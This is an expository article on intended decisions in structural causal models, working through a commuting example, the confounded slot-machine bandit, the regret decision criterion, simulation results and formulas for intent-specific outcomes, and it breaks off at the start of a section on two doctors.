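# Intended decisions in structural causal models, and how they differ from observed actions

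## Structural causal models and the definition of an intended decision

An intended decision is the choice that an actor is about to carry out, before anything changes it. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to work out causes and effects from data and assumptions, define it within a structural causal model. Such a model consists of one equation for each recorded variable and a probability distribution over unrecorded background factors. One of the equations can describe how a person or machine decides, and the intended decision is the value that this equation gives on a particular occasion. Actors usually do what they intend, so a record of their actions is usually also a record of their intentions. The two differ when a coin flip, a rule, a superior or the actor's own second thoughts determine the action instead.

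Intended decisions are useful because people react to factors missing from the data. If those factors also affect the outcome, then what someone was about to do gives information about them, which can help predict what would happen if that person did something else. Papers on the subject also call an intended decision an "intent", a "natural choice" or a "predilection".

### A model of a commute

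For example, a commuter named Nora either cycles to work or takes the train each morning. Her notebook has three entries per day: the forecast (W, dry or wet), what she did (X, cycle or train), and whether the trip took less than forty minutes (Y, 1 if so and 0 if not). It does not record whether she left the house early or late (U). Another background factor, N, stands for everything else that can delay a trip, such as punctures and signal faults, and is a random number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

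Her decision follows the equation X = cycle if the forecast is dry and she leaves late, and X = train otherwise. When she is late, she takes the bicycle because she can't bear to stand on a platform. The trip follows the equation Y = 1 if N is smaller than q(X, U), where q is the chance of a quick trip. Early in the morning the streets are empty and trains are rare, but later the streets are full and there is a train every few minutes.

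| Chance of a quick trip, q | Leaves early | Leaves late |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Takes the train | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The forecast also has an equation, in which the weather determines W. To finish the model, suppose Nora leaves early on half of all days and late on the other half, regardless of the forecast and of N.

That is a complete structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a long tutorial on machines that learn by acting, gives the general form four parts: the background variables, the recorded variables, a function for each recorded variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function takes as input the variable's observed parents, which are the recorded variables that enter its equation directly, and a subset of the background variables. Setting the values of the background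 variables and solving the equations in order produces one day's entry in the notebook.

U is a hidden confounder because it affects both the decision and the outcome. Whether a factor counts as hidden depends on the observer. A neighbour who sees Nora leave each morning observes U, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observers differ in which variables they record.

The model also contains an equation for the decision itself, which determines the action when the learner does not intervene. The intended decision is the output of this equation and could not be defined without it. Standard models in reinforcement learning have no such equation, because the action is what the learner wants to choose.

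### Seeing, forcing and imagining

Someone who only reads the notebook sees the natural regime, in which nothing overrides Nora. On dry days, she cycles exactly when she is late, so 50% of her cycling trips on those days are quick. She takes the train exactly when she is early, and 60% of those trips are quick, so the train looks better.

Now suppose somebody forces the choice. The notation do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving all the others alone. Under do(X = cycle), Nora cycles on both early and late days, and the chance of a quick trip is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 70%. Under do(X = train), it is the average of 0.6 and 0.7, or 65%. So cycling is better on average, although the notebook suggested the reverse. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the do operation to econometrics papers of 1943 and 1960.

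We can also use the model to answer questions about a single morning. The symbol Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes, for one fixed setting u of all the background factors, when the constant x replaces the equation for X. Suppose Nora leaves late on a dry day and N is 0.6. She cycles, and the trip is slow because 0.6 is not below 0.5. To find Y_train(u), we keep the late start and the same value of N, but replace the equation for X with "train". The trip is now quick, because 0.6 is below 0.7. The statement that Nora would have got there in time if she had taken the train that morning is called a counterfactual.

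Averages of these values can combine what happened with what did not. E[Y_train | X = cycle] is the expected outcome of taking the train on days when Nora cycled. On dry days, the days she cycled are the late days, so the value is 0.7. Neither the notebook (0.6 for train days) nor the forced experiment (0.65) contains that number, but the equations determine it. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out, a counterfactual can have a definite value even when no available experiment can measure it.

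### The definition

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, took up a notion that the same three computer scientists had introduced two years before and gave it this formula:

I = f_X(pa_X, u_X)

X is a decision variable that somebody could, in principle, set from outside. The function f_X determines X in the natural regime. Its inputs are pa_X, the values that the observed parents of X have taken on this occasion, and u_X, the values of the hidden factors. Its output is I, which they call the agent's intent, on the condition that it arises "without any external intervention". On a dry morning when Nora leaves late, pa_X is "dry", u_X is "late" and I is "cycle".

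The lower-case letters matter. An intention in this sense belongs to one occasion with its particular circumstances; it isn't a standing preference for bicycles.

*Counterfactual Randomization* (Forney and Bareinboim, 2018) restates the definition for an actor deciding about a single unit t, such as a day, a customer or a job applicant. The intended choice is the one the actor "would make observationally" for that unit, given its own configuration of hidden factors, U_t = u_t. The formula is the same except that both inputs now have the index t. This version makes it clearer that the function belongs to an actor, so two people can have different functions and intend different things for the same unit. The word "would" also allows for an actor who never gets to act. If Nora's sister decides how Nora travels on Tuesday, Nora's intention for Tuesday is still the output of Nora's equation with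 Tuesday's inputs.

Forney and colleagues describe intent as a proxy for the hidden factors that cause it. How good the proxy is depends on f_X. On dry days Nora intends to cycle if and only if she is late, so her intention fully reveals her departure time. On wet days she intends to take the train regardless of the time, so her intention reveals nothing about her departure time.

### The intention as a separate node

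This definition is hard to combine with do(X = x), because the operation deletes the equation for X, whose output was the intention. Richardson and Robins (2023) note in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* that, in the theory built on do, intervening on a variable rules out observing the value it would have taken naturally. In the rival theory of potential outcomes, which starts from quantities like Y_x, one can at least imagine seeing the natural value and then, an instant later, setting the variable to something else.

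The remedy is to give the intention a node of its own. Bareinboim and colleagues do this by adding a variable, X' in their notation and I here, which inherits the actor's old equation. The realized action X then gets a new equation, a policy π that may take the intention as its input. In the commuting example the arrows run as follows:

forecast W and departure time U → intention I → realized action X → outcome Y, with a further arrow from U straight to Y

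The equation for Y contains X and U but not I. This assumes that intending to cycle has no effect on the trip unless Nora actually cycles. If she has already changed into cycling clothes when somebody sends her to the station, and she loses five minutes changing back, the assumption fails and the model needs an arrow from I to Y.

The policy at the node for X can copy the intention, so that X = I. This is the natural regime again, and on dry days Nora's trip is quick 55% of the time (the average of 0.6 when early and 0.5 when late). If the policy instead ignores the intention and tosses a coin between bicycle and train, the share of quick trips rises to 67.5%, halfway between the 70% and 65% found above. Forney and colleagues use this contrast to separate observational data, where the policy copies the intention, from experimental data, where it ignores the intention and follows a random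 device.

A policy can also respond to the intention. Suppose Nora tapes a note to her front door telling her to take whichever option she was not about to take. On late days she was about to cycle, so she takes the train and has a 70% chance of a quick trip. On early days she was about to take the train, so she cycles and has a 90% chance. The average is 80%, which is better than copying, the coin, or always cycling, and she doesn't need to look at a clock. This result depends on intent-specific outcomes, written E[Y_x | I = i], which are the expected outcomes of action x among the cases in which the actor intended i.

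*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) defines responding policies in general form, as rules that take the natural value f_X(pa_X, u_X) and return a probability for each possible action. An ordinary policy can depend only on recorded causes, such as the forecast, while a responding policy also depends on hidden causes through the natural value. A responding policy therefore does not cut the arrows that lead into the decision. The hidden factors still influence what the actor is about to do and, through the rule, what the actor does.

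A responding policy can ignore the intention, so the best responding policy never does worse than the best policy that always ignores it. Bareinboim and colleagues state this as a theorem. They also say that the advantage disappears if no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome, because the intention then gives no information about how either action would turn out. Nora's note is useful only because departure time affects both her choice and her trip.

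### Why an override leaves the intention unchanged

I_x denotes the intention that the actor would have had if someone had set the action to x, with the subscript used as it was for Y. Forney and Bareinboim state in a footnote that I_x = I for every x. Their reason is that intent is a "pre-treatment variable", meaning that it is already settled when the action occurs.

Setting X to x replaces only the equation for X. The inputs to the equation for I are the forecast and the departure time, and X influences neither of them. So for any fixed setting of the background factors, I has the same value with or without the override. For example, if a coin flip sends Nora to the station, it changes how she travels, but her intended decision is still whatever she was about to do when the coin landed.

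Statisticians have drawn the same distinction using other methods. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, distinguishes the intended treatment from the applied treatment, where "treatment" means the action under study. He adds a regime indicator, which records whether someone has set the treatment or left it to take its course (the "idle" regime). In the idle regime, the applied treatment is the same as the intended one. In his framework, intervening on a variable cannot affect that variable's intended value. Dawid draws this distinction without counterfactuals, which he considers unnecessary for choosing between actions.

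Richardson and Robins represent the intended decision in a graph by splitting the treatment node in two. One half keeps the incoming arrows and holds the treatment's natural value, which is the intended decision. The other keeps the outgoing arrows and holds the value imposed by the intervention. No arrow joins the halves, so the imposed value cannot affect the natural one. They consider the extra variable necessary in Dawid's theory because, without it, the theory could not distinguish a causal relationship from a coincidental match between natural and forced data. They also object to structural causal models as commonly used, arguing that the usual assumption of independent error terms is untestable and far stronger than most purposes require. The intended decision does not depend on that assumption, and their agreement that it is needed carries more weight because they are critics of these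 models.

Richardson and Robins tie this invariance to the view that the natural value is determined before anyone decides to intervene, so it can fail when the actor expects the override. If the note has been on Nora's door for a month, she may start reaching for the bicycle because she wants to be sent to the train. Her equation then has a new input, the expected override, and the old f_X no longer describes her. The invariance also covers only one decision at a time. Forcing Nora onto the train on Monday cannot change what she intended on Monday, but it may change what she intends on Tuesday. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, when one decision affects another, the natural value of the later one depends on the action the policy chose for the earlier one.

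### When the override agrees with the intention

Suppose the coin comes up "cycle" on a morning when Nora was going to cycle anyway. Then nothing about the day should differ from a day with no coin. This is the consistency rule, and in symbols it reads

E[Y_x | X = x] = E[Y | X = x]

Both sides of the rule refer to the natural regime, where X and I are equal, so the condition X = x selects the cases in which the actor intended x. In these cases f_X already gives x, so replacing it with the constant x changes no value in the model, and Y_x(u) = Y(u). Averaging over these cases gives the rule. For Nora on dry days, E[Y_cycle | X = cycle] is 0.5, the same value as in the notebook for her cycling days.

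Under this rule, ordinary records already contain the intent-specific outcome of every action that people took as intended, but not the outcome of x for people who intended something else. The rule also explains a notation that can confuse newcomers. Papers often write E[Y_x | X = x'], with X on both sides of the bar. The x' after the bar is what the actor intended, and the subscript x is what the actor would do instead.

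Richardson and Robins regard consistency as close to a tautology, since it is implicit in the notion of an ideal intervention, which sets the action and interferes with nothing else. Real overrides may interfere with more. If Nora's employer orders her to cycle and she resents it enough to dawdle, the order has affected her pace as well as X, and her commanded rides will be slower than her voluntary ones even on days when she was going to cycle anyway.

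### What the definition leaves out

Nora need not know what causes her intention. She may believe that she cycles when she feels energetic, and never have noticed the link with her departure time. Forney and colleagues say that the actor need not measure or even acknowledge the factors that influence the intention, and they cite work in cognitive science on decisions that people make under influences unknown to them. The gamblers in their example do not know what draws them to a particular slot machine.

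The formula also doesn't include a goal, a plan or a desired result. In ordinary language, a gardener who waters a plant intends it to grow, but in the formula the intention would be just "water". The definition therefore applies to a thermostat, which has an f_X, and would apply to a falling stone if one treated its path as a decision. Some readers will think "intent" is the wrong word for this. But the definition makes the quantity easy to work with, because one can know the intention from the actor's next move without knowing anything about the actor's mind.

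The equation also has no separate term for slips. Suppose Nora, half asleep, means to walk to the station but unlocks the bicycle out of habit. In the model, drowsiness is one more hidden input to f_X and the output is "cycle", although a bystander would say she intended to take the train. Forney and Bareinboim treat error this way in a simulation of prescribing physicians. They put a 4% rate of random human error inside the functions that generate the intentions, so a lapse becomes part of what the simulated physician intends. One could instead place an error term between I and X, as one would want for a darts player who aims at one spot and hits another, but the definition does not include one.

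People change their minds while deciding, and Bareinboim and colleagues hold that only the last choice in the sequence counts as the intention, whatever path led to it. If Nora thinks of the train at breakfast, of the bicycle while she looks for her shoes, and has her hand on the bicycle lock when she reads the note, her intention is to cycle. Her earlier wavering is part of f_X, and what she does after reading the note belongs to the policy. This seems right, but the equations don't determine where deliberation stops and an override begins. If someone always has second thoughts at the door, those thoughts are part of f_X, and the modeller would have to draw the line later.

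Just before defining intent, Forney and colleagues distinguish "actions" from "acts". Actions are reactive choices, which result from an agent's environment, beliefs and other causes, while acts are deliberate choices, which come from rational decision-making or from interventions that sever those causal influences. Philosophers and lawyers would class intention as deliberate, but in the formula it is reactive, since I is the output of f_X, the equation for what the agent does in response to its causes. When Nora reads the note, puts the bicycle back and walks to the station, we would ordinarily say that she intends to take the train from the moment she changes her mind. In the model, her intention that morning was to cycle, and taking the train was an act.

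## Slot machines that exploit a gambler's habits

Nobody planned for Nora's departure time to affect both her choice and her trip, but in the example that brought intended decisions into machine learning, somebody set up the link on purpose. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino whose owners have learned how customers pick slot machines and have programmed the machines to pay badly when customers pick them that way.

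The casino has two machines, M1 and M2. Two factors together predict which one a gambler will play: whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) or sober (D = 0), and whether a machine is blinking (B = 1) or not (B = 0). Half of the gamblers are drunk, the blinking is on half of the time, and the two factors are independent. The decision equation is

X = D XOR B

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 stands for M1 and 1 for M2, so a sober gambler plays M1 when the blinking is off and M2 when it is on, and a drunk gambler does the opposite. The gamblers don't know about the pattern, and nobody outside the casino records either factor, so both are hidden confounders.

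Sensors in the machines detect whether the player is drunk, and the machines set the chance of winning to suit the situation:

| Chance of winning | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Plays M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

An asterisk marks the machine that the gambler plays if nobody interferes. It is always the worse of the two.

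### Three win rates from one table

In the natural regime, every gambler ends up in a cell with an asterisk. The four situations are equally likely, so the chance of winning is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4, or 15%. Sorting the records by machine gives the same 15% win rate for each, because each machine has one asterisked cell of 0.10 and one of 0.20.

Now suppose a coin flip decides which machine each gambler plays. The gamblers assigned to M1 come from all four situations, and they win (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 of the time, or 30%. Those assigned to M2 win (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 of the time, which is also 30%.

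Finally, suppose each gambler notices which machine he is about to play and plays the other one. Those who were about to play M1 are either sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking. They win on M2 50% and 40% of the time, respectively. Those who were about to play M2 win 50% and 40% of the time on M1. The average is 45% in both groups, three times the rate under free choice.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through the same casino example in their 2026 tutorial, but at one point they mistakenly give the win rate for playing a fixed machine as 0.15. Their own equation gives 0.30. Reversing the intended choice therefore raises the win rate by 15 percentage points over playing a fixed machine or choosing by coin flip, and by 30 points over choosing freely.

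In the story, a new law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit players at random from the casino floor, pay them to play a random machine, and find a win rate of exactly 30%. In the 2026 version, suspicious customers have already collected records showing a 15% win rate, but the state dismisses them as merely observational. The inspectors' experiment correctly measures how often the machines pay players who are assigned to them. But the casino's customers choose their own machines, and the rejected records show that they win only 15% of the time, so the casino is breaking the law if the law is meant to protect customers.

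A gambler's intention is also more useful here than either hidden factor alone. If he knew only whether he was drunk, he would find that both machines pay 30% either way. If he knew only whether the machines were blinking, he could play M1 when they were and M2 when they weren't, and win 35% of the time. Knowing his intention lets him win 45% of the time, the same as knowing both factors, because the better machine is always the one he wasn't going to play. A gambler about to play M1 can infer only that he is either drunk at a blinking machine or sober at one that isn't blinking, but M2 is better in both cases.

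It is a little odd to treat blinking lights as hidden, and a referee for *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* said so in a report published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared. The referee remarked that in reality one could observe both factors and then easily do better than 30%. The 2026 tutorial has a more natural story. The machines stand in pairs, one blinking and noisy and the other silent, and a gambler who arrives at one either stays or switches to its neighbour. Sober gamblers are shy and end up at the silent machine, while drunk ones end up at the noisy one. The tutorial uses 1 for staying and 0 for switching, so it has to negate the XOR rule, but the payouts and the three win rates are unchanged.

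The casino's scheme is easier to see in this version. Sober gamblers win 10% of the time on silent machines and 50% on blinking ones, while drunk gamblers win 40% on silent machines and 20% on blinking ones. A customer who always played the blinking machine, drunk or sober, would win 35% of the time. The trick is therefore safest against people who don't think of the lights as information, and the example works best with a factor that is hard to notice.

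### The regret decision criterion

The usual rule for choosing among uncertain actions is to take the action a with the highest E[Y_a], the average outcome if everyone took it. In the casino this rule is useless, because the average is 0.30 for both machines. Bareinboim and colleagues proposed in 2015 that an actor whose intended decision is i should instead take the action with the highest

E[Y_a | I = i]

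They named this the regret decision criterion. Before pulling the lever, the gambler asks whether he would do better by following his inclination or by going against it. The 2026 tutorial has the same rule under the name "counterfactual decision criterion". In the casino, the intent-specific outcomes that the rule compares are:

| Chance of winning | Was about to play M1 | Was about to play M2 |
|---|---|---|
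| Plays M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Plays M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The 2015 paper writes X = i after the bar instead of I = i. Another referee found that confusing, because statisticians normally read "given X = 1" as "given that I actually played machine 1". The three researchers explained in their reply, which NIPS published with the reports, that X = 1 can stand for the intention because the same factors drive both the intention and the action that would have followed without deliberation.

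The criterion picks out the best of the responding policies, so it can't do worse than the best fixed action. The proof takes only a few lines. Let a* be the best fixed action. For gamblers who intend i, a* is one of the options that the criterion compares, so

max over a of E[Y_a | I = i] ≥ E[Y_a* | I = i]

Multiplying both sides by P(I = i), the share of gamblers who intend i, and summing over all intentions gives the win rate under the criterion on the left and E[Y_a*], the win rate of the best fixed action, on the right. Replacing a* with i in the same argument shows that the criterion also never does worse than letting everyone do as they intended.

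The criterion ties with the best fixed action if one action is best for every intention. This always happens without hidden confounding, because E[Y_a | I = i] then equals E[Y_a] for every i, but it can also happen when there is confounding. Suppose M1 paid 60% to people who intended to play it and 40% to everyone else, while M2 paid these groups 30% and 20%. The intention would then help predict a gambler's luck, but everybody should play M1. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* proves that, under certain conditions on the causal graph, the best policy that ignores the intention is as good as the best policy that uses it.

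All of this assumes the true win rates are known. A gambler who has to learn them by playing, and who takes intentions into account, has K × K win rates to learn for K machines instead of K. The 2026 tutorial analyses a learner that keeps a separate set of estimates for each intended action. The upper bound on the winnings this learner loses while learning grows in proportion to K, compared with the square root of K for a learner with a single set of estimates. If intentions turn out to be irrelevant, the extra learning brings no benefit. One of the referees asked about this case in 2015 and thought the new method would probably do slightly worse than a standard one.

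### The simulations

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is the problem of learning by trial and error which of several actions pays best while losing as little as possible. Thompson sampling, a common method for solving it, keeps a probability distribution for each machine's win rate. On each play, it draws one random number from each distribution, plays the machine with the highest draw, and updates that machine's distribution with the result. Machines with few plays have wide distributions, so they still get played sometimes.

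Bareinboim and colleagues ran three versions in the casino, each for 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured regret, how much the player loses compared with someone who knows D and B in every round and always plays the better machine.

| Algorithm | Uses the current intention | Uses records of free choices | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | no | no | 150.47 |
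| Thompson sampling with the intention as context | yes | no | 11.03 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | yes | yes | 0.94 |

The standard version ignores the player's intention and compares the two machines overall. The second version keeps separate estimates for rounds in which the player was about to play M1 and rounds in which he was about to play M2. The causal version does this too, but it starts with the records from the casino floor, which show that following the intention wins 15% of the time, so it has to learn only what happens when the player goes against his intention. It also scales down the draw for whichever option currently looks worse, so that an early lead has more effect.

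These results agree with simple arithmetic. A player who can't tell the machines apart wins 30% of the time instead of 45%, a loss of 0.15 wins per round, or 150 over 1,000 rounds. The standard algorithm therefore did no better than choosing at random, and more rounds wouldn't have helped it. Following the intention instead of reversing it loses an average of 0.30 wins per round, so a regret of 11.03 is equivalent to about 37 wrong choices out of 1,000, and a regret of 0.94 to about three. The standard deviations were around 15 for all three algorithms, roughly the variation that luck alone produces over 1,000 bets.

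Nearly all of the improvement came from using the intention at all. Switching from the first algorithm to the second reduced regret by about 139 units, and switching to the third reduced it by another 10.

A second simulation used payouts for which the floor records and the experiment favor different machines. Under free choice, M1 won 40% of the time and M2 won 15%. When a coin chose the machine, M1 won 35% and M2 won 37.5%. A gambler relying on the floor records would therefore choose M1, and one relying on the experiment would choose M2, but the best policy is again to reverse one's intention. People about to play M1 win 60% of the time on M2, and people about to play M2 win 30% on M1, so reversing wins 45% overall. The mean regrets were 83.56 for the standard algorithm, 13.39 with the intention as context, and 4.71 for the causal version. Always playing M2 would give a regret of 75. The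 standard algorithm did slightly worse because the two machines' averages are so close that it takes a long time to learn which is higher.

### Is the intention just another context variable?

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age, and can learn a different best action for each value of it. One referee argued that if somebody can measure the gambler's intention before he pulls the lever, the casino is "just" a contextual bandit and existing algorithms can solve it. The referee also asked why the causal algorithm received the floor records in the simulations while the context algorithm didn't, and expected the context algorithm to do at least as well with the same data.

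A different referee made a similar point more concretely. If we replace the two machines with two options, "follow your intuition" and "go against it", an ordinary bandit algorithm would soon learn to go against intuition. The referee is clearly right about this casino.

In the rebuttal that NIPS published, the three researchers conceded much of this. They agreed that contextual algorithms can solve the problem by treating the intention as context, and called this the essence of their proposal. They said their new contributions were distinguishing the intended action from the executed one in bandit problems, using that distinction to let the learner start with information from records of free choices, and showing that a modified Thompson sampling algorithm performs much better as a result. They added that with two actions, recorded intentions aren't needed.

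A footnote in the published paper covers the same subject less directly. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the problem doesn't map uniquely onto a contextual bandit, because when there is confounding, not every variable is legitimate to condition on. Deciding which variables are legitimate requires knowing how the data arise, and the intention is one of them. This is true, and it is a good reason to be careful about adding variables to an analysis, but it doesn't show that the intention differs from other legitimate context variables.

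In the 2026 tutorial, Bareinboim and colleagues give two further replies. First, an intended action is a different kind of thing from a context. It is the value of X only when nobody intervenes, and an intervention replaces it, whereas a context such as age stays the same whether the learner watches or acts. Second, standard learning algorithms discard the actor's inclination when they randomize. An algorithm can use the intention as context only if it performs a new type of intervention, which reads the intention before setting the action.

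These replies don't refute the claim that existing algorithms can solve the problem. The tutorial's own algorithm runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intended action, and someone treating the intention as context would do the same. The context algorithm's result of 11.03 also supports the claim, because its remaining disadvantage came from missing data and the weighting trick. The replies better explain why nobody had been using this context. A patient's age is in the file whoever chooses the treatment, but the intention exists only if somebody lets the decision process run until just before the end. A system that takes over the decision never produces the intention.

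The tutorial also states that in some environment, every algorithm that ignores intentions must lose at least 0.5 per round, and it cites the casino as the example. But the casino's payouts give a loss of only 0.15 per round. The statement would fit a casino where gamblers never won on the machine they intended to play and always won on the other. Reversing their intentions would then win every time, while sticking to one machine would win half the time.

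By the consistency rule, a record of free choices is also a record of intentions. This is the one real difference between an intention and an ordinary context variable such as age. If a hospital never recorded its patients' ages, nobody could use its files to work out how well each treatment works at each age.

### Solving for the missing number

With two actions, this is enough to find the intent-specific outcomes without intercepting anybody. Consider the players whom the inspectors' coin sent to M1. Half of them were going to play M1 anyway, and the floor records show that such people win 15% of the time. The other half were going to play M2. Call their unknown win rate z. The inspectors found 30% overall, so

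0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z

and z is 0.45. The calculation for M2 is the same. A gambler who has read the floor records and the inspectors' report can therefore work out that he should reverse his choice, although the inspectors never asked a single player what he wanted. All he has to know is which machine he himself is about to play.

In general, if p is the share of people who choose action a when left alone,

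E[Y_a | I ≠ a] = (E[Y_a] − p × E[Y | X = a]) / (1 − p)

A referee pointed out that Shpitser and Pearl had already published the formula before 2015. Its standing seems to have risen over time, since the three researchers recall in the rebuttal that Pearl first called it an "algebraic trick", then a triumph of counterfactual analysis, and later turned it into a "paradox of inevitable regret".

Dividing by 1 − p makes the estimate less precise. In the casino, p is one half, so any error in the inspectors' figure doubles. If they tested 400 players on each machine and the floor records covered 400 plays of each, the estimate of z would be 0.45, with a margin of error of about 0.10. If 95% of people chose a when left alone, errors in the experiment would grow twentyfold, because only 5% of its participants would belong to the group of interest.

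The equation can also be used to test its own assumptions. The rate z must be between 0 and 1, so with these floor records, the inspectors' figure for each machine must be between 7.5% and 57.5%. A figure of 60% would mean that something was wrong. For instance, the inspectors might have recruited a different sort of player, or the machines might detect people taking part in an experiment.

Even when the numbers pass this check, the result applies to our gambler only if his choices come from the same decision equation as those in the records. The rebuttal's statement that the approach needs "no modeling assumptions whatsoever" is therefore too strong. The referee who raised the context objection also noticed that combining one's own play with other players' records assumes that all players form intentions the same way.

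*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) recasts the casino as a clinic where rich patients, who are healthier in general, always take the treatment, and poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. The paper points out that overruling a patient or a doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the data that the regret decision criterion needs may not exist. The algebra solves part of this problem because it needs only a completed trial and ordinary medical records, and nobody has to overrule a stated intention. But a trial that assigns treatments at random also overrides people's choices. Where that is unacceptable too, there is no trial to supply the left side of the equation.

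### Four machines

The calculation depends on there being only one group of people who intended something else. Forney and colleagues enlarged the casino in 2017 to four machines, numbered 0 to 3, with the decision equation X = B + 2D. Each combination of drunkenness and blinking now leads to a different machine, so the intention reveals both hidden factors completely. The payouts are:

| Chance of winning | Intended 0 | Intended 1 | Intended 2 | Intended 3 |
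|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 0 | 0.20* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Plays 1 | 0.60 | 0.20* | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Plays 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20* | 0.30 |
| Plays 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20* |

Gamblers who choose freely win 20% of the time on every machine. An investigator who assigns machines at random finds a 40% win rate on every machine. The best policy is to play the machine after the one the gambler intends to play (1 instead of 0, 2 instead of 1, 3 instead of 2, and 0 instead of 3), which wins 60% of the time.

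Suppose again that a gambler has only the floor records and the investigator's results. For machine 0, he knows the cell with the asterisk, and he knows that a quarter of gamblers intend each machine. Writing a, b and c for the three other cells in the row, he has

0.40 = 0.25 × (0.20 + a + b + c)

so a + b + c = 1.4. Nothing more follows. Each of the three could be 0, in which case the other two might both be 0.7. Each could also be 1, with 0.4 left over for the other two. The range from 0 to 1 is where any probability must lie anyway, so the two data sets together put no limit at all on any single cell. The same holds for the other three machines, which makes twelve unknown cells and only four equations.

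This ignorance can cost a gambler money. Suppose a second casino had the rows and columns of the table swapped. The cells with asterisks would stay where they are and every row would still average 0.40, so the floor records and the investigator's results would match the first casino's. But in the second casino the best policy is to play the previous machine, and playing the next one wins only 30% of the time. A gambler could not tell from any amount of ordinary data which of the two casinos he was in.

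The twelve unknown cells add up to 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, so their average is about 0.467. If every gambler avoided the machine he was about to play and picked one of the other three at random, 46.7% of them would win, which is more than if they all played the same machine. The two data sets identify this figure only as an average over all gamblers. They are consistent with a casino where people who intend to play machine 0 win 20% of the time there and never win elsewhere, so switching would make those people worse off.

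An experimenter can fill in the table's missing cells by intercepting gamblers just before they play, noting which machine each one intended to use, and then assigning a machine at random. The win rate in each cell can then be calculated directly from the results. Forney and colleagues prove that this works for any number of actions. They write that researchers had previously believed these quantities could be found only for two actions or under special conditions on the causal graph.

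### Two formulas with the same content

An intercepting gambler needs many rounds to fill in the table, and Forney and colleagues wanted to speed this up with the investigator's results. They proposed two formulas. To write them compactly, let c(r, w) be the win rate on machine r among people who intended w, let p(w) be the share of people who intended w, and let

S(r) = E[Y_r] − the sum of c(r, i) × p(i) over all intentions i other than w

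S(r) is what remains of the coin-toss average for machine r after subtracting the contributions of everyone who didn't intend w.

The "cross-intent" formula is the same algebra as in the two-machine casino, with more groups:

c(r, w) = S(r) / p(w)

The "cross-arm" formula brings in a second machine, s:

c(r, w) = S(r) × c(s, w) / S(s)

Forney and colleagues describe the cross-arm formula as a way to learn about machine r from rounds in which people with the same intention played a different machine. That would be very useful if it were so. But the coin-toss average for machine s is also a weighted average over the intention groups, and subtracting every group except w leaves only the contribution of w. In symbols, S(s) = p(w) × c(s, w). Putting this into the cross-arm formula gives

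c(r, w) = S(r) × c(s, w) / (p(w) × c(s, w)) = S(r) / p(w)

which is the cross-intent formula. The win rate on machine s cancels out (the cross-arm formula is undefined if that rate is zero). So in the population, where there is no sampling error, the cross-arm formula adds no information, and it can't reduce the number of unknown cells.

To find the win rate on machine 0 among people who intended machine 1, we first subtract the contribution of the rest of the row, 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.60) = 0.325, from 0.40. This gives S(0) = 0.075, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.30, as in the table. For the cross-arm formula with machine 2, S(2) is 0.40 − 0.25 × (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.15 and c(2, 1) is 0.60, so their ratio is 0.25. This ratio is the share of people who intend machine 1, so the formula uses machine 2 only to calculate indirectly what we can count from the floor records.

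With limited data, the two formulas give different estimates because their sampling errors differ. Forney and colleagues combined both estimates with the direct counts, giving more weight to those with less variance. Whether including the cross-arm estimate helps or hurts depends on noise. If the floor records are large, they already give p(w) almost exactly, so replacing that value with a ratio of two noisy estimates seems more likely to hurt.

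In simulations of 3,000 rounds, repeated 1,000 times, the combined method still did well, with a mean regret of 42.23 in the four-machine casino, compared with 65.04 for the method from 2015. By the arithmetic used above, an algorithm that ignored intentions would lose 0.20 per round, or about 600 in total. Both methods used the current intention and the floor records, but only the combined one had the investigator's results. In a second set of payouts, one machine had the highest coin-toss average but was the best choice only for people who already intended to play it. The mean regrets there were 36.91 for the combined method and 64.70 for the 2015 method.

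The algebra suggests that the improvement came from reducing the number of cells the gambler had to learn by playing. A gambler who intercepts his own choices and has no other data must learn all sixteen. The floor records give him the four on the diagonal. The investigator's results give him one equation for each machine, so once he has learned two of the three remaining cells in a row, he can calculate the third by subtraction. That leaves eight cells to learn. The cross-intent formula alone is enough for this subtraction. Forney and colleagues did not report a run without the cross-arm formula, so their results don't show whether it contributed anything.

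## Two doctors who choose differently for the same patient

All the gamblers in the casino choose machines by the same equation, so each can learn from the others' records. Forney and Bareinboim dropped this assumption in an example about two doctors who see the same kinds of patients but prescribe by different rules. Hidden factors affect both what each doctor prescribes and how well the drugs work, but one doctor's intentions give no information about which drug is better.

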